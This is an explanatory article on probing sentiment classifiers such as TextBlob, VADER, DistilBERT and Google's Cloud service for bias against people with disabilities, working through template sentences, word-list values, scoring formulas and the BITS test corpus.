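# Testing sentiment classifiers for disability bias with template sentences

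## Sentiment scores and the idea of a disability probe

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of text by how positive or negative it is. A program takes a sentence, a product review or a social media post and returns either a label (positive, negative and usually neutral) or a sentiment score, most often a number from -1 for the most negative text to +1 for the most positive. Companies apply it to reviews and market surveys, and *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) also lists political campaigns and automated trading as uses. A disability probe tests such a program with sentences that are identical except for one phrase, such as "blind" or "with a disability". The researcher runs the sentences through the program and compares the scores. If a sentence about a blind neighbour scores as more negative than the same sentence about a tall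 neighbour, the difference is due to that phrase alone.

### Who uses the scores, and what a wrong one could do

Both companies and public bodies use sentiment analysis. In the United Kingdom, the Friends and Family Test, a survey of patients' experience of care, had gathered 75 million pieces of feedback by the end of 2019 and was growing by about 1.3 million a month, more than many health organisations can read by hand. In *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback*, Khanbhai and colleagues (2025) tested software that sorts such comments automatically. In New Zealand, 37 of 50 government agencies reported at least one use of AI in a 2024 survey, and Digital.govt.nz lists automated sentiment analysis among the uses.

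Sentiment classifiers range from word lists to large language models. Microsoft has published a prompt that tells a language model to label each response to a US government consultation on AI as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Much older tools are also still in use. VADER, released in 2014, looks up words in a list of fixed values and adjusts the total by rules. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) applied it to Reddit posts because it needs no labelled data and very little computing power.

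Some of this research concerns disability or illness directly. *Sentiment Analysis of Cochlear Implants in the r/Cochlear Implants Subreddit* (Dimitroyannis, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) used TextBlob, a free Python library, to gauge opinion in a forum about a surgical device for hearing loss. *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* (Rutter, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) used VADER to compare posts by people over 50 with and without a diagnosis of depression. On the social network Bluesky, posts by those with a diagnosis scored slightly more negative (a correlation of -0.16). A tool that lowers the score whenever the word "deaf" or "depression" appears would distort the results of both kinds of study. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) points out that people with disabilities are more likely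 than others to write about disability. Part of any gap between two groups of writers could therefore come from their vocabulary rather than their mood, and a correlation alone cannot separate the two.

The same problem arises in opinion research. Díaz and colleagues give the example of automated polling about old age, which might wrongly suggest that the public is hostile to programmes such as Medicare and Social Security. In patient feedback, a comment such as "I am blind and came in by the side entrance" contains no complaint. But users of VADER commonly count any score below -0.05 as negative, so even a small penalty on the word "blind" would make the comment count as negative, and a clinic with many blind patients would appear to serve its patients badly. Khanbhai and colleagues found that their software's results differed in some care settings because patients there used different words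 from the adult inpatients whose comments the team had used to develop it. Further coding and testing dealt with the problem. The disability cases are still hypothetical, because a probe measures scores and not the decisions that people base on them.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Several disability studies test toxicity models alongside sentiment tools. A toxicity score estimates how likely people are to find a comment abusive. Many of the published scores come from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic language as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity differs from negative sentiment, since "My dog died this morning" is negative but not toxic, and a cheerful insult may be toxic even if most of its words are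 positive.

The scales also run in opposite directions. Perspective's scores go from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse. In examples Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2020, "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The likely harm differs too. Websites use toxicity scores to moderate comments, so an inflated score can delay or suppress a disabled person's comment. A sentiment score that is too low misrepresents the comment but leaves it in place. Results for either type of score are therefore weak evidence about the other. The Perspective measurements also can't be repeated after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of the service.

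### Building a probe

The simplest published example uses TextBlob. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) fills the gap in "My neighbour is a ___ person" with different words. The fixed sentence is a template, and the gap is its slot. A perturbation replaces one phrase in the slot with another and keeps everything else the same. Two resulting sentences that differ only in the phrase under test form a minimal pair.

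A score for the "blind" sentence means little until there is something to compare it with. The phrase that fills the slot in the comparison sentence is the control phrase, and the result of the probe is the score difference, which is the score of the sentence with the disability phrase minus the score of its comparison sentence. With "tall" as the control phrase, the calculation for "blind" is

score difference = (-0.50) - 0.00 = -0.50.

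The table gives TextBlob's scores for four versions of the sentence, with the differences that follow from two possible controls.

| Phrase in the slot | Sentiment score | Difference from "tall" | Difference from "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.00 | control | |
| beautiful | 0.85 | | control |
| mentally handicapped | -0.10 | -0.10 | -0.95 |
| blind | -0.50 | -0.50 | -1.35 |

"Beautiful" is a poor control because it is a compliment, so the last column mostly measures the effect of the compliment. Few researchers would make that mistake, but less obvious versions of it are common because almost any adjective has some sentiment of its own. One way to avoid this is to use no adjective. Hutchinson and colleagues compared each disability phrase with a plain "he" or "she". *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) uses control sentences that mention no group. Such a control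 measures the effect of adding the phrase, but the two sentences then differ in length and sometimes in grammar, so they are not quite a minimal pair.

Oddly, "mentally handicapped", which many people now find offensive, lowers the score by a tenth of a point, while the ordinary word "blind" lowers it by half a point. This is because of TextBlob's word list. A single pair can reflect a quirk of one word or sentence, so researchers use many templates and phrases, average the score differences and test whether the average is reliably different from zero.

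### Where the method came from

Disability probes took their form from earlier work on gender, race and age. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences made from eleven templates. Seven have one slot for a person and another for an emotion word ("The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking"). The other four have no emotion word ("I saw my mom in the market"). The person slot takes either one of 40 first names, chosen because Americans associate them with African American or European American women and men, or a phrase from one of ten matched pairs, such as "my mom" and "my dad".

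The systems tested came from SemEval-2018, a research competition that asked teams to predict the strength of emotions in tweets. The organisers added the corpus as a second test set, and the teams learned its purpose only afterwards. Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions. Of these, 36 predicted sentiment in the sense used here, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rest predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness.

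Of the 36 sentiment submissions, 31 consistently favoured one gender, with 22 giving higher scores to the sentences about women and 9 to those about men. For race, 29 submissions gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, four gave higher scores to those with African American names, and three showed no significant difference. The differences were small. Among submissions with a significant result, the average difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, although the largest difference on a single pair reached 0.34. These averages over hundreds of pairs are not directly comparable with TextBlob's gap of 0.50 between "tall" and "blind", a quarter of its longer scale, because Venkit and Wilson picked that pair as an illustration.

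In the 2018 results, statistical significance depended on how consistent the gender differences were, not on their size. On the anger task, the 12 submissions with no significant gender difference had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, which cancelled out but were more than twice the gaps of the other submissions. Most of the submissions with no significant difference were also poor at rating real tweets, so a disability probe could likewise find no significant difference in an inaccurate tool. The average gaps for sentiment were slightly larger in the templates without emotion words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad infer that a word for a person can have more influence on the score when the rest of the sentence is neutral, as it is in the template "My neighbour is a ___ person".

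The researchers could not say what caused the differences, because they lacked details of the resources each team had used. A simple baseline system trained only on the competition's tweets also showed small gender and race differences, so the labelled tweets were one source, though probably not the only one.

Díaz and colleagues used real sentences instead of invented ones. They took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers in which "old" referred to people or ageing, made a copy of each with "young" instead, and ran all 242 through 15 sentiment tools. The "young" sentences were 66% more likely to be rated positive rather than neutral. For example, "This young guy was 3 or 4 feet from the tide line" scored better than the same sentence with "old". The chance of a negative rating hardly changed, and when the team analysed each tool separately, only 4 of the 15 were significantly more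 likely to rate the "young" version positive.

Díaz and colleagues present the 66% as a result across all the tools, but their statistical model lets the effect vary with the type of tool. Strictly, the figure applies to tools that rely on word lists and that their makers had not validated on social media. For the corresponding tools that learn from labelled examples, multiplying the published coefficients gives 1.66 × 0.59, or about 0.98, which is practically no effect.

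Swapping "old" for "young" cannot show whether "old" lowers the score or "young" raises it, so the team added a control in a further experiment. They used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them) to generate an "older", a "younger" and a control variant of each of 500 common adjectives. Sentences with the "older" adjectives were 0.91 times as likely as the controls to score positive, and those with the "younger" adjectives were 1.09 times as likely. The team also trained their own classifier on more than a million tweets. It was 13.61% more likely to classify a sentence as positive when "young" replaced "old", but this fell to 1.18% after they removed tweets containing either word from the training data.

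### The assumption behind the score difference

Kiritchenko and Mohammad based their test on the premise that a system should give equal ratings to two sentences that differ only in the gender or race of the person mentioned. Disability probes apply the same premise, so a disability phrase should leave the score unchanged. Venkit and colleagues define disability bias as treating a person with a disability less favourably than someone without one in similar circumstances, and their null hypothesis is that all groups will receive the same scores in the same contexts.

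Few people would dispute the assumption for gender and race, but it is open to dispute for disability, because some of the phrases name things that people suffer from. "Depression" is a diagnosis and also an everyday word for misery. Someone who writes "I have depression" may well mean to report something bad, in which case a score below zero is accurate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad allow that some learned associations are useful, and give the example of "cockroach", which people often mention when they describe something unpleasant. A defender of the assumption can reply that a template such as "My neighbour is a blind person" identifies a neighbour and expresses no feeling. Venkit and Wilson describe such attributes as ones "that unbiased human readers would consider neutral", but only readers' own ratings can settle whether that is true. It seems more likely to hold for "deaf" than for "depression",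 which is a reason to distrust any single figure for disability as a whole.

This stems from an older disagreement about what disability is. Venkit and Wilson appeal to the social model of disability, which distinguishes a person's impairment from the barriers that society puts in their way. Blindness is an impairment, for example, while a website that doesn't work with a blind woman's screen reader is a barrier that disables her. On this view, "blind" is a plain description, and a tool that lowers a sentence's score for containing it repeats the attitude that the model's proponents criticise. Someone who thinks of blindness chiefly as a medical misfortune will find a slightly negative score less surprising.

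Disabled people and researchers are also divided over wording. Some prefer person-first language, which puts the person before the condition ("a person with a disability"), and others prefer identity-first language, which treats the condition as part of who someone is ("a disabled person"). Venkit and Wilson included both forms in their test sentences. A tool may assign different values to "disability" and "disabled", so a probe that uses only one form can't show how the tool scores the other.

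Finally, the control phrase is harder to choose for disability than for gender. "My mom" pairs naturally with "my dad", but the counterpart of "blind" is "sighted", which people seldom use unless they are already discussing blindness, and "tall" is an arbitrary substitute. Some of the score difference may therefore come from the control phrase, just as some of the age effect came from "young".

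## How four kinds of tool turn a sentence into a score

A score difference also depends on how the tool calculates its scores. Venkit and Wilson tested four sentiment tools in 2021. TextBlob averages word values from a list, while VADER adds up such values and compresses the total. DistilBERT is a neural network that outputs probabilities, and Google's Cloud Natural Language API is a commercial service whose model is not public. A drop of 0.30 therefore does not mean the same thing in each tool. The lists behind TextBlob and VADER are public, so anyone can trace their scores back to the entries that produced them.

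### TextBlob: averages of listed values

TextBlob contains two sentiment analysers. The code walk-through *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* shows that the default is PatternAnalyzer. TextBlob's *API Reference* calls this analyser's sentiment score polarity. The word values come from Pattern, an older Python library by Tom De Smedt and Walter Daelemans. Debian, a free operating system, distributes a copy of Pattern that includes the word list, *en-sentiment.xml*.

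Each entry in the file gives a short definition and a value for one sense of one word. "Blind" has three entries, for "unable to see", "unable or unwilling to perceive or understand" and "not based on reason or evidence". The value is -0.5 in all three.

TextBlob averages a word's values over all its senses, without working out which sense the writer meant. It then averages the results over the words in the sentence that have an entry, so if only one word has an entry, the sentence's score is that word's average. The table compares these averages with the scores Venkit and Wilson published for "My neighbour is a ___ person".

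| Word in the slot | Values of its senses | Average | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| black | 0.0, -0.4, -0.1 | -0.17 | -0.16 |
| blind | -0.5, -0.5, -0.5 | -0.50 | -0.50 |

The entries reproduce the published scores, except that the last digit for "black" looks cut off rather than rounded. They also confirm that TextBlob averages only the words that have entries. If it counted the other five words in the "blind" sentence as zeros, the score would be -0.08.

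"Black" and "blind" both lower the score, but for different reasons. The sense of "black" that refers to a racial group has a value of 0.0, but the sentence scores below zero because TextBlob mixes in the values for "extremely dark" (-0.4) and the colour (-0.1). Software that could pick the right sense would fix this. It would not fix "blind", because the entry for "unable to see" is itself -0.5, as low as the entry for unreasoning belief. Any fault there is in the value that someone gave to the literal meaning.

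"Autistic" and "disabled" have one entry each, both with a value of -0.2. "Disability" has no entry. So "My neighbour is a disabled person" should score -0.2 and "My neighbour is a person with a disability" 0.0. This gap between identity-first and person-first language comes from the makers' choice to include mainly adjectives. "Able" has a value of 0.5 in all four of its senses, one of which is "having a strong healthy body". If "able" were the control phrase for "disabled", it would account for 0.5 of the 0.7-point difference, the same flaw that "beautiful" has.

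### Three ways to score zero

A TextBlob score of 0.0 often means only that the tool found no words it could score, not that the sentence is neutral. In *Counting Feeling*, Moro ran the opening sentence of an academic essay through PatternAnalyzer and got 0.0 because none of the words was in its list. Debian's copy of the list also has no entries for "depression", "deficit" or "disorder" where they would appear alphabetically. TextBlob can therefore score "My neighbour has depression" as 0.0 without containing any information about depression.

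A word can also have an entry and still score zero. The five senses of "different" have values of 0.0, -0.5, 0.5, 0.0 and 0.0, which average to zero. Other entries, such as "daily", have a value of 0.0. If a sentence has no other scored word, a zero-valued word has the same effect as an unlisted one. If it does have another scored word, the effects differ, because a zero-valued word counts towards the average and an unlisted word does not. A sentence whose only scored word is "beautiful" gets 0.85. Adding an unlisted word leaves the score at 0.85, while adding "different" cuts it to 0.43.

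The general rule is easy to write down. Suppose a sentence has n scored words with an average of m, and the disability phrase adds one more with a value of v. If none of them modifies another, then

score difference = (v - m) / (n + 1).

When the sentence has no scored words, the difference is v. Otherwise the disability word pulls the average towards its own value. "My neighbour has a beautiful garden" scores 0.85. Adding "blind" before "neighbour" lowers the score to 0.18, a difference of about -0.68, which is larger in magnitude than the value of "blind". "My neighbour has an awful garden" scores -1.0, the value of "awful", and adding "blind" raises the score to -0.75. In a probe whose templates include strongly negative words, "blind" could therefore improve the score, even though its value in the list is well below zero.

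A TextBlob probe gives the clearest result when the templates contain no scored words other than the disability term. The result is then that term's value in TextBlob's word list, which the researcher could have looked up without running any sentences.

### "Mentally" and "deaf"

"Mentally handicapped" scored -0.10 in the neighbour sentence, probably because of the adverb. When Pattern loads its list, it copies each adjective's value to the corresponding adverb, so "terribly" gets the value of "terrible" and "mentally" gets the value of "mental". This step improves accuracy by one percentage point, according to a note in Debian's *\_\_init\_\_.py*, the file that contains it. The published score would be explained if "mental" had a value of -0.1 and "handicapped" had no entry. In that case "handicapped", the word many people find offensive, would not affect the score.

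"Deaf" is harder to explain. Debian's list doesn't include it, so the word should leave a TextBlob score unchanged. Yet Venkit and Wilson name "deaf" among TextBlob's most negative terms, along with "blind" and "autistic". In a 2023 follow-up, Venkit and colleagues added each term to their test sentences and reported the average change in score. For TextBlob, the changes were -0.445 for "blind", -0.337 for "deaf", -0.100 for "mentally handicapped", -0.012 for "physically handicapped" and 0.000 for "autism".

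The averaging rule allows a check on these numbers. Over any fixed set of sentences, the average difference must equal a × v - b, where v is the word's value and a and b depend only on the sentences. If "physically" has a value of 0.0, then b is 0.012, and the figure for "blind" gives a = 0.866. With "mentally" at -0.1, the rule then predicts -0.099 for "mentally handicapped", almost exactly the published -0.100. "Autism" also fits, because an unlisted word should change nothing. For "deaf", the rule implies a value of about -0.38.

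So the copy of TextBlob that the researchers ran seems to have had a clearly negative value for "deaf". The entry may be out of order in Debian's file, which is not strictly alphabetical ("ahw" comes after "awkward"), or the researchers' copy may differ from Debian's. The two can't differ by much, because Moro puts TextBlob's list at 2,918 words and its version at 1.3, and Debian's file has the same version number and, without its header and closing lines, about the same number of entries. (Some words have several entries, so the number of distinct words is smaller.) Anyone with TextBlob installed can settle the question by scoring the word "deaf". A paper that reports such a probe should give the versions of both the list and the library, which TextBlob numbers separately. The library's documentation covers release 0.19.0.

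### Who chose TextBlob's values

According to Moro, De Smedt and Daelemans collected online book reviews in Dutch, rated the 1,000 most frequent adjectives by hand, and then repeated the work for other languages, including English. A program inferred values for related words and senses from those already rated. Moro stresses that the ratings were the two researchers' own judgement, and that this is normal practice in the field. But a word that is negative in a book review need not be negative in a description of a person. For example, a reviewer who calls a character "blind" may well mean that the character misses the obvious.

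It is not clear whether a person or a program supplied the -0.5 for "unable to see". According to the header of Debian's copy, a reliability of 1.0 marks a hand-rated adjective and 0.7 marks an inferred one. But the entries for "blind" have a "confidence" of 0.9 and the entry for "autistic" has 0.8, and the header has no explanation of either number. The header also gives an accuracy of 75% on a standard set of English film reviews, but errors in single words may cancel out over a whole review, which can't happen in a template with only one scored word.

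### VADER: ratings by ten people

VADER's values also belong to single words, but more people helped set them. According to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), without seeing them in a sentence. VADER's makers, C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert, kept only the items with a nonzero average rating and a standard deviation below 2.5, which left just over 7,500. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5.

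Rating words out of context has the same weakness as averaging over senses. Someone who sees "blind" alone may think of a blind person, blind rage or a blind alley, so the average rating mixes whichever senses the ten raters had in mind.

The quality checks may add to the problem. According to sentibank's *VADER*, the raters, who were hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had to pass an English test and match known ratings 90% of the time in training. They earned a bonus for matching the group's average, and Hutto and Gilbert discarded whole batches from workers whose ratings of pre-checked words strayed too far from the established ones. These checks are sensible ways to catch careless work, but they also reward raters for guessing what others will answer. A rater who considered "blind" a neutral description had a financial reason to rate it lower if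 she expected the others to do so. VADER's list is therefore better evidence of common associations than of what any particular group, such as blind people, would call neutral.

### VADER's rules and formula

VADER adjusts each word's value according to the words around it. The version in NLTK, a popular Python toolkit, applies these main rules, with constants from Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

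- An intensifier such as "very" strengthens a scored word by 0.293, and "slightly" weakens it by the same amount. The effect shrinks a little with distance and ends after three words.
- A negating word up to three words earlier multiplies the value by -0.74. The list includes "not", "cannot", "without" and "despite".
- A scored word in capitals gains 0.733 in strength if the rest of the text is not all in capitals.
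- "But" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens the total by 0.292.

VADER then adds up the adjusted values. If s is the total, the sentiment score, which VADER calls the compound score, is

compound = s / √(s² + 15).

The formula keeps the result between -1 and +1. It is steepest near zero and flattens out as the total grows in either direction.

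In "I have a friend", "friend" has a value of 2.2 and the other words have none, so the total is s = 2.2 and the score is 2.2 / √(4.84 + 15) = 0.494. If we add a disability word with a value of -1.7, the total falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.5 / √(0.25 + 15) = 0.128, a score difference of -0.366. The table shows how adding the same word would change the score of sentences with other scored words.

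| Other scored word in the sentence | Score without the disability word | Score with it | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.000 | -0.402 | -0.402 |
| friend (2.2) | 0.494 | 0.128 | -0.366 |
| great (3.1) | 0.625 | 0.340 | -0.285 |
| horrible (-2.5) | -0.542 | -0.735 | -0.193 |

TextBlob averages word scores, so a negative word can raise the score of a very negative sentence. VADER adds them, so in these sentences the word always lowers the score, but it lowers the score of a neutral sentence twice as much as that of a sentence with "horrible". Two research teams could therefore test the same word with different templates and report quite different amounts of bias. Venkit and colleagues found an average difference of -0.316 for "blind", which is within the range in the table, so a value of around -1.7 for that word is plausible.

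They found a difference of +0.012 each for "deaf", "mentally handicapped" and "physically handicapped". Three phrases would be very unlikely to agree to three decimal places if their words had values of their own. Probably none of the words is in VADER's list, and the small difference comes from the comparison sentences. As with TextBlob, this doesn't mean that anyone judged the words neutral. Hutto and Gilbert may never have asked the raters about "deaf", or the ratings may have averaged exactly zero or varied too much to pass the consistency test.

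### Effects of VADER's rules on disability phrases

The negation rule can affect a disability probe even when the disability phrase contains no scored word. "A woman gave great advice" scores 0.625 if "great" is the only word with a value. In "A woman who cannot walk gave great advice", the word "cannot" stands three places before "great", so VADER multiplies the value of "great", 3.1, by -0.74, and the score drops to -0.510. The word "without" has the same effect in "A man without sight gave great advice". The score difference of -1.13 is several times the difference that "blind" causes, although the advice is great in both cases.

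If the sentence had one more word between "cannot" and "great", the rule would not apply and the score would go back to 0.625. Researchers testing descriptions such as "who cannot walk" should therefore vary the distance between the phrase and any emotion word. Otherwise they may mistake a flaw in VADER's handling of grammar for an association with disability.

VADER also returns the shares of a text that are positive, negative and neutral, but these are a poor choice for a probe because adding an unscored word can change them. Hutto and colleagues' code counts each unscored word as one unit of neutral text, though it skips one-letter words. In "I have a friend", the positive share is 3.2 / 4.2, or 0.762. If "deaf" is unscored, "I have a deaf friend" has the same compound score, but the positive share falls to 3.2 / 5.2, or 0.615. Any other unscored word of two or more letters would lower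 the share by the same amount, including "tall" if it is also unscored.

### Cut-offs

Many users ignore the scores and only count labels. *Stance Prediction and Analysis of Twitter data* (2023) compared the two list-based tools on posts about Ghana's 2020 presidential election. It used the common VADER cut-offs of -0.05 for negative posts and 0.05 for positive ones, and a cut-off of zero for TextBlob. VADER agreed with human labels on 76.9% of the posts and TextBlob on 71.2%.

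With a TextBlob cut-off at zero, any score below zero counts as negative, so the -0.2 for "disabled" or the -0.1 for "mentally handicapped" is enough to turn a plain sentence negative. In VADER, a single scored word can make a sentence positive or negative if its value is more than about 0.19 from zero, on a scale from -4 to 4. But "I have a friend" stays positive even when its score drops from 0.494 to 0.128, so a study that counted only labels would miss a large difference in scores. Neutral templates exaggerate the effect on labels, and templates with emotion words can hide it.

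### DistilBERT and the missing neutral class

TextBlob's second analyser, which users have to select, is a simple statistical model trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative. It has no neutral category, so even neutral text must be classified as one or the other. Moro gave it the same academic sentence, a definition of sentiment analysis, that had scored 0.0 with the default analyser. The model rated the sentence positive with a probability of 0.992.

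DistilBERT is a more capable model with the same problem. It is a smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In sentiment analysis, the name usually refers to a version fine-tuned on SST-2, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews. SST-2 leaves out neutral examples, so the model has only two labels, positive and negative. "My neighbour is a tall person" expresses no opinion, but the classifier must still divide its probability between the two.

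The model first computes one raw number, called a logit, for each label. Let d be the positive logit minus the negative one. The probability of the positive label is then

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d)),

and the negative label gets the rest. At d = 0 both have a probability of 0.5. That is the closest the model can come to "neutral", but it is also the result for a sentence with equally strong signs of praise and complaint.

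To compare DistilBERT with TextBlob, a researcher has to turn these probabilities into a score from -1 to +1. One method, signed confidence, takes the probability of the winning label and adds a minus sign if that label is negative. Another subtracts P(negative) from P(positive) to give a difference, d. Both scores fall in this range, but the two methods can give very different gaps between the same two sentences. In each row of the next table, a disability phrase lowers d by exactly 0.4.

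| Change in d | Difference in signed confidence | Difference in P(positive) - P(negative) |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.2 to -0.2 | -1.10 | -0.20 |
| from 0.6 to 0.2 | -0.10 | -0.19 |
| from 3.0 to 2.6 | -0.02 | -0.04 |

In the first row, the probability of the positive label falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Signed confidence turns this small change into a jump from +0.55 to -0.55, because the method cannot produce scores between -0.5 and +0.5. Neutral templates, such as a sentence about a neighbour, tend to fall near the boundary between the labels, so signed confidence distorts their scores most.

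The subtraction method has no such gap, but it still compresses differences when the model is nearly certain, as the last row shows. VADER's formula causes a similar flattening. Reporting the change in d avoids both problems, and all three rows would then show the same effect of -0.4.

Venkit and Wilson say the scores of all their sentiment tools are standardised to run from -1 to +1, which fits either method. Which method they used affects how to read the later results. Venkit and colleagues report an average difference of -0.305 for "deaf" with DistilBERT. With signed confidence, that average could arise if about 28% of the sentences moved just across the boundary between positive and negative and the rest didn't change. With either method, it could also arise if 15% went from near-certain positive to near-certain negative, or if almost every sentence became moderately more negative. A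 histogram of the score differences, or the share of sentences that changed label, would distinguish these three kinds of bias.

In DistilBERT, the effect of "deaf" depends on the whole sentence and on associations the model learned in training, so there is no entry for the word to look up, as there is in a word list. TextBlob and DistilBERT have similar averages for "deaf" (-0.337 and -0.305), but correcting TextBlob would take one edit to a text file, while correcting DistilBERT would mean retraining or otherwise altering the network.

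### Google Cloud and other commercial services

Google's service returns a sentiment score and a magnitude. The magnitude measures how much emotion the text contains, whether positive or negative. It starts at zero and has no upper limit. Longer texts tend to have higher magnitudes because each emotional passage adds to the total.

Magnitude helps distinguish texts that have similar scores. A bus timetable and a review that praises the ramp but condemns the staff may both score near zero, but only the review will have a high magnitude. In a probe made of single short sentences, magnitude usually adds little, since there is no room for opposing feelings to cancel. It becomes useful when researchers put disability phrases into longer comments, where a phrase can raise the magnitude without changing the score.

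Venkit and colleagues report small score differences for Google's service, with averages between -0.008 and -0.018 for five terms. "Deaf" had the lowest average, and "blind" averaged -0.017. "Blind" moved TextBlob's score about 26 times as far. This does not prove that Google's model is 26 times less biased, because the two tools may use different parts of the scale for ordinary sentences. A fairer comparison would divide each difference by the typical spread of the tool's scores on real text, or by its response to a mildly negative word such as "boring".

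Other companies' services return labels with probabilities. Amazon Comprehend labels text as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Microsoft's Azure Language service labels each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and uses "mixed" only for whole documents that contain both positive and negative sentences. A service with a neutral class can label "My neighbour is a blind person" as neutral, which the two-label DistilBERT cannot do.

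When a tool returns a probability for each class, researchers must choose how to turn those probabilities into one score. They usually subtract the negative probability from the positive one. Suppose a control sentence gets 0.10 positive, 0.80 neutral and 0.10 negative, and adding the disability phrase changes this to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The score falls from 0.00 to -0.20, but the label stays neutral. If the 0.20 lost from neutral went to "mixed" instead, the score would not change either. Readers can see such shifts in full only if researchers publish all the probabilities, not just the labels or a single score.

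These services also change over time. Google has offered versions 1 and 2 of its interface, and the 2021 tests came before version 2. A company can even update the model behind an interface without changing the version number. Anyone with a saved copy of TextBlob's list can recalculate its score of -0.50 for "blind" by hand, but nobody can rerun a test on a cloud model that its owner has replaced. The only lasting record of such a test is its date and the full set of raw outputs.

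## Hand-written templates: the BITS corpus

Most of the scores given so far for words such as "blind" and "deaf" come from the Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS), a set of English test sentences that Venkit and Wilson released in 2021. Venkit and colleagues published a revised version in 2023. Both times, the researchers ran the sentences through VADER, TextBlob, Google's service, DistilBERT and two toxicity models, and concluded that all six are biased against people with disabilities. The scores support that conclusion better for some tools than for others, and several of the published figures contradict each other.

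### Ten templates and twenty terms

BITS follows the design of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, an earlier test for gender and race bias. Five of the ten BITS templates are neutral and have one slot for a group term. The other five have a second slot for a word that describes an emotion or an event. The table uses the 2023 wording and numbering.

| Neutral templates | Templates with an emotion or event word |
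|---|---|
| T1. They are parents of a ___ child. | T6. They were (emotion) because of the ___ neighbour. |
| T2. There was a ___ person at school. | T7. My ___ friend made me feel (emotion). |
| T3. I have a ___ friend. | T8. The dinner with my ___ sibling was (event). |
| T4. I am a ___ student. | T9. They conversed about the ___ child, which (emotion) them. |
| T5. My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden. | T10. The ___ person was in a (event) situation. |

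The second slot takes words from seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, pleasant surprise and unpleasant surprise. (The 2023 paper mentions eight emotions but lists seven.) Each category has three emotion words, such as "enraged", and three event words, such as "dreadful". Five of the seven categories are negative, so most of these sentences are unpleasant even without a group term.

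The group terms come in four sets of five. The researchers changed the ordinary adjectives between the two versions.

| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clinical terms | autism spectrum disorder, attention deficit disorder, depression, hearing loss, visual impairment |
| Everyday terms | autistic, physically handicapped, mentally handicapped, deaf, blind |
| Non-disabled terms | neurotypical, enabled, non-disabled, visually enabled, allistic (not autistic) |
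| Ordinary adjectives, 2021 | ordinary, presentable, tall, stout, muscular |
| Ordinary adjectives, 2023 | good, new, great, big, high |

Venkit and Wilson chose the clinical terms by consulting a US government health agency's pages on disability, and the everyday terms by reading a random sample of 2,000 tweets. The 2023 adjectives are the five most common in English.

The published sentence counts are hard to reproduce. Venkit and Wilson give 1,126 sentences in their abstract and 1,560 in the body of the same paper. The 2023 version has 1,920, including 420 new control sentences with no group term. Using every combination of templates and words would give 2,200 sentences, of which 100 are neutral (5 templates × 20 terms) and 2,100 contain an emotion or event word (5 × 20 × 21). The 1,500 sentences with a group term in the 2023 version would fit two words per emotion instead of three, since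 100 + (5 × 20 × 14) = 1,500. If 1,126 is right, some terms appear in more sentences than others, because 1,126 is not a multiple of 20.

The corpus has 420 control sentences, but without a group term the templates can produce at most 110 different sentences, 5 neutral ones and 105 others. The control set must therefore contain repeats, or variants that the paper does not describe. Repeats do not necessarily shift an average, but they make a significance test look more certain than it should.

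### Three measures of sensitivity

The 2021 paper compared group averages. The 2023 paper uses perturbation sensitivity analysis, a method that Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell designed for names and described in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019). They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and measured how much the scores changed. With their sentiment model, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names in the same comment averaged between 0.36 and 0.42.

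BITS uses three of the method's measures. Let x be a control sentence, x_n the same sentence with phrase n added, and f the tool's score. Then

ScoreSense = the average over all sentences of f(x_n) - f(x)

ScoreDev = the average over all sentences of the standard deviation of f(x_n) across phrases

LabelDistance = the average over all phrases of 1 - |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the last formula, A is the set of sentences the tool labels positive without the phrase, and B is the set it labels positive with the phrase. ScoreSense is the average score difference. Four invented sentences and two invented phrases are enough to work through all three measures.

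| Sentence | No phrase | With phrase P | With phrase Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | -0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | -0.50 | -0.60 | -0.60 |

Phrase P changes the four scores by -0.40, -0.40, -0.30 and -0.10, so its ScoreSense is -0.30. Phrase Q has a ScoreSense of -0.10, so the average for the two phrases is -0.20.

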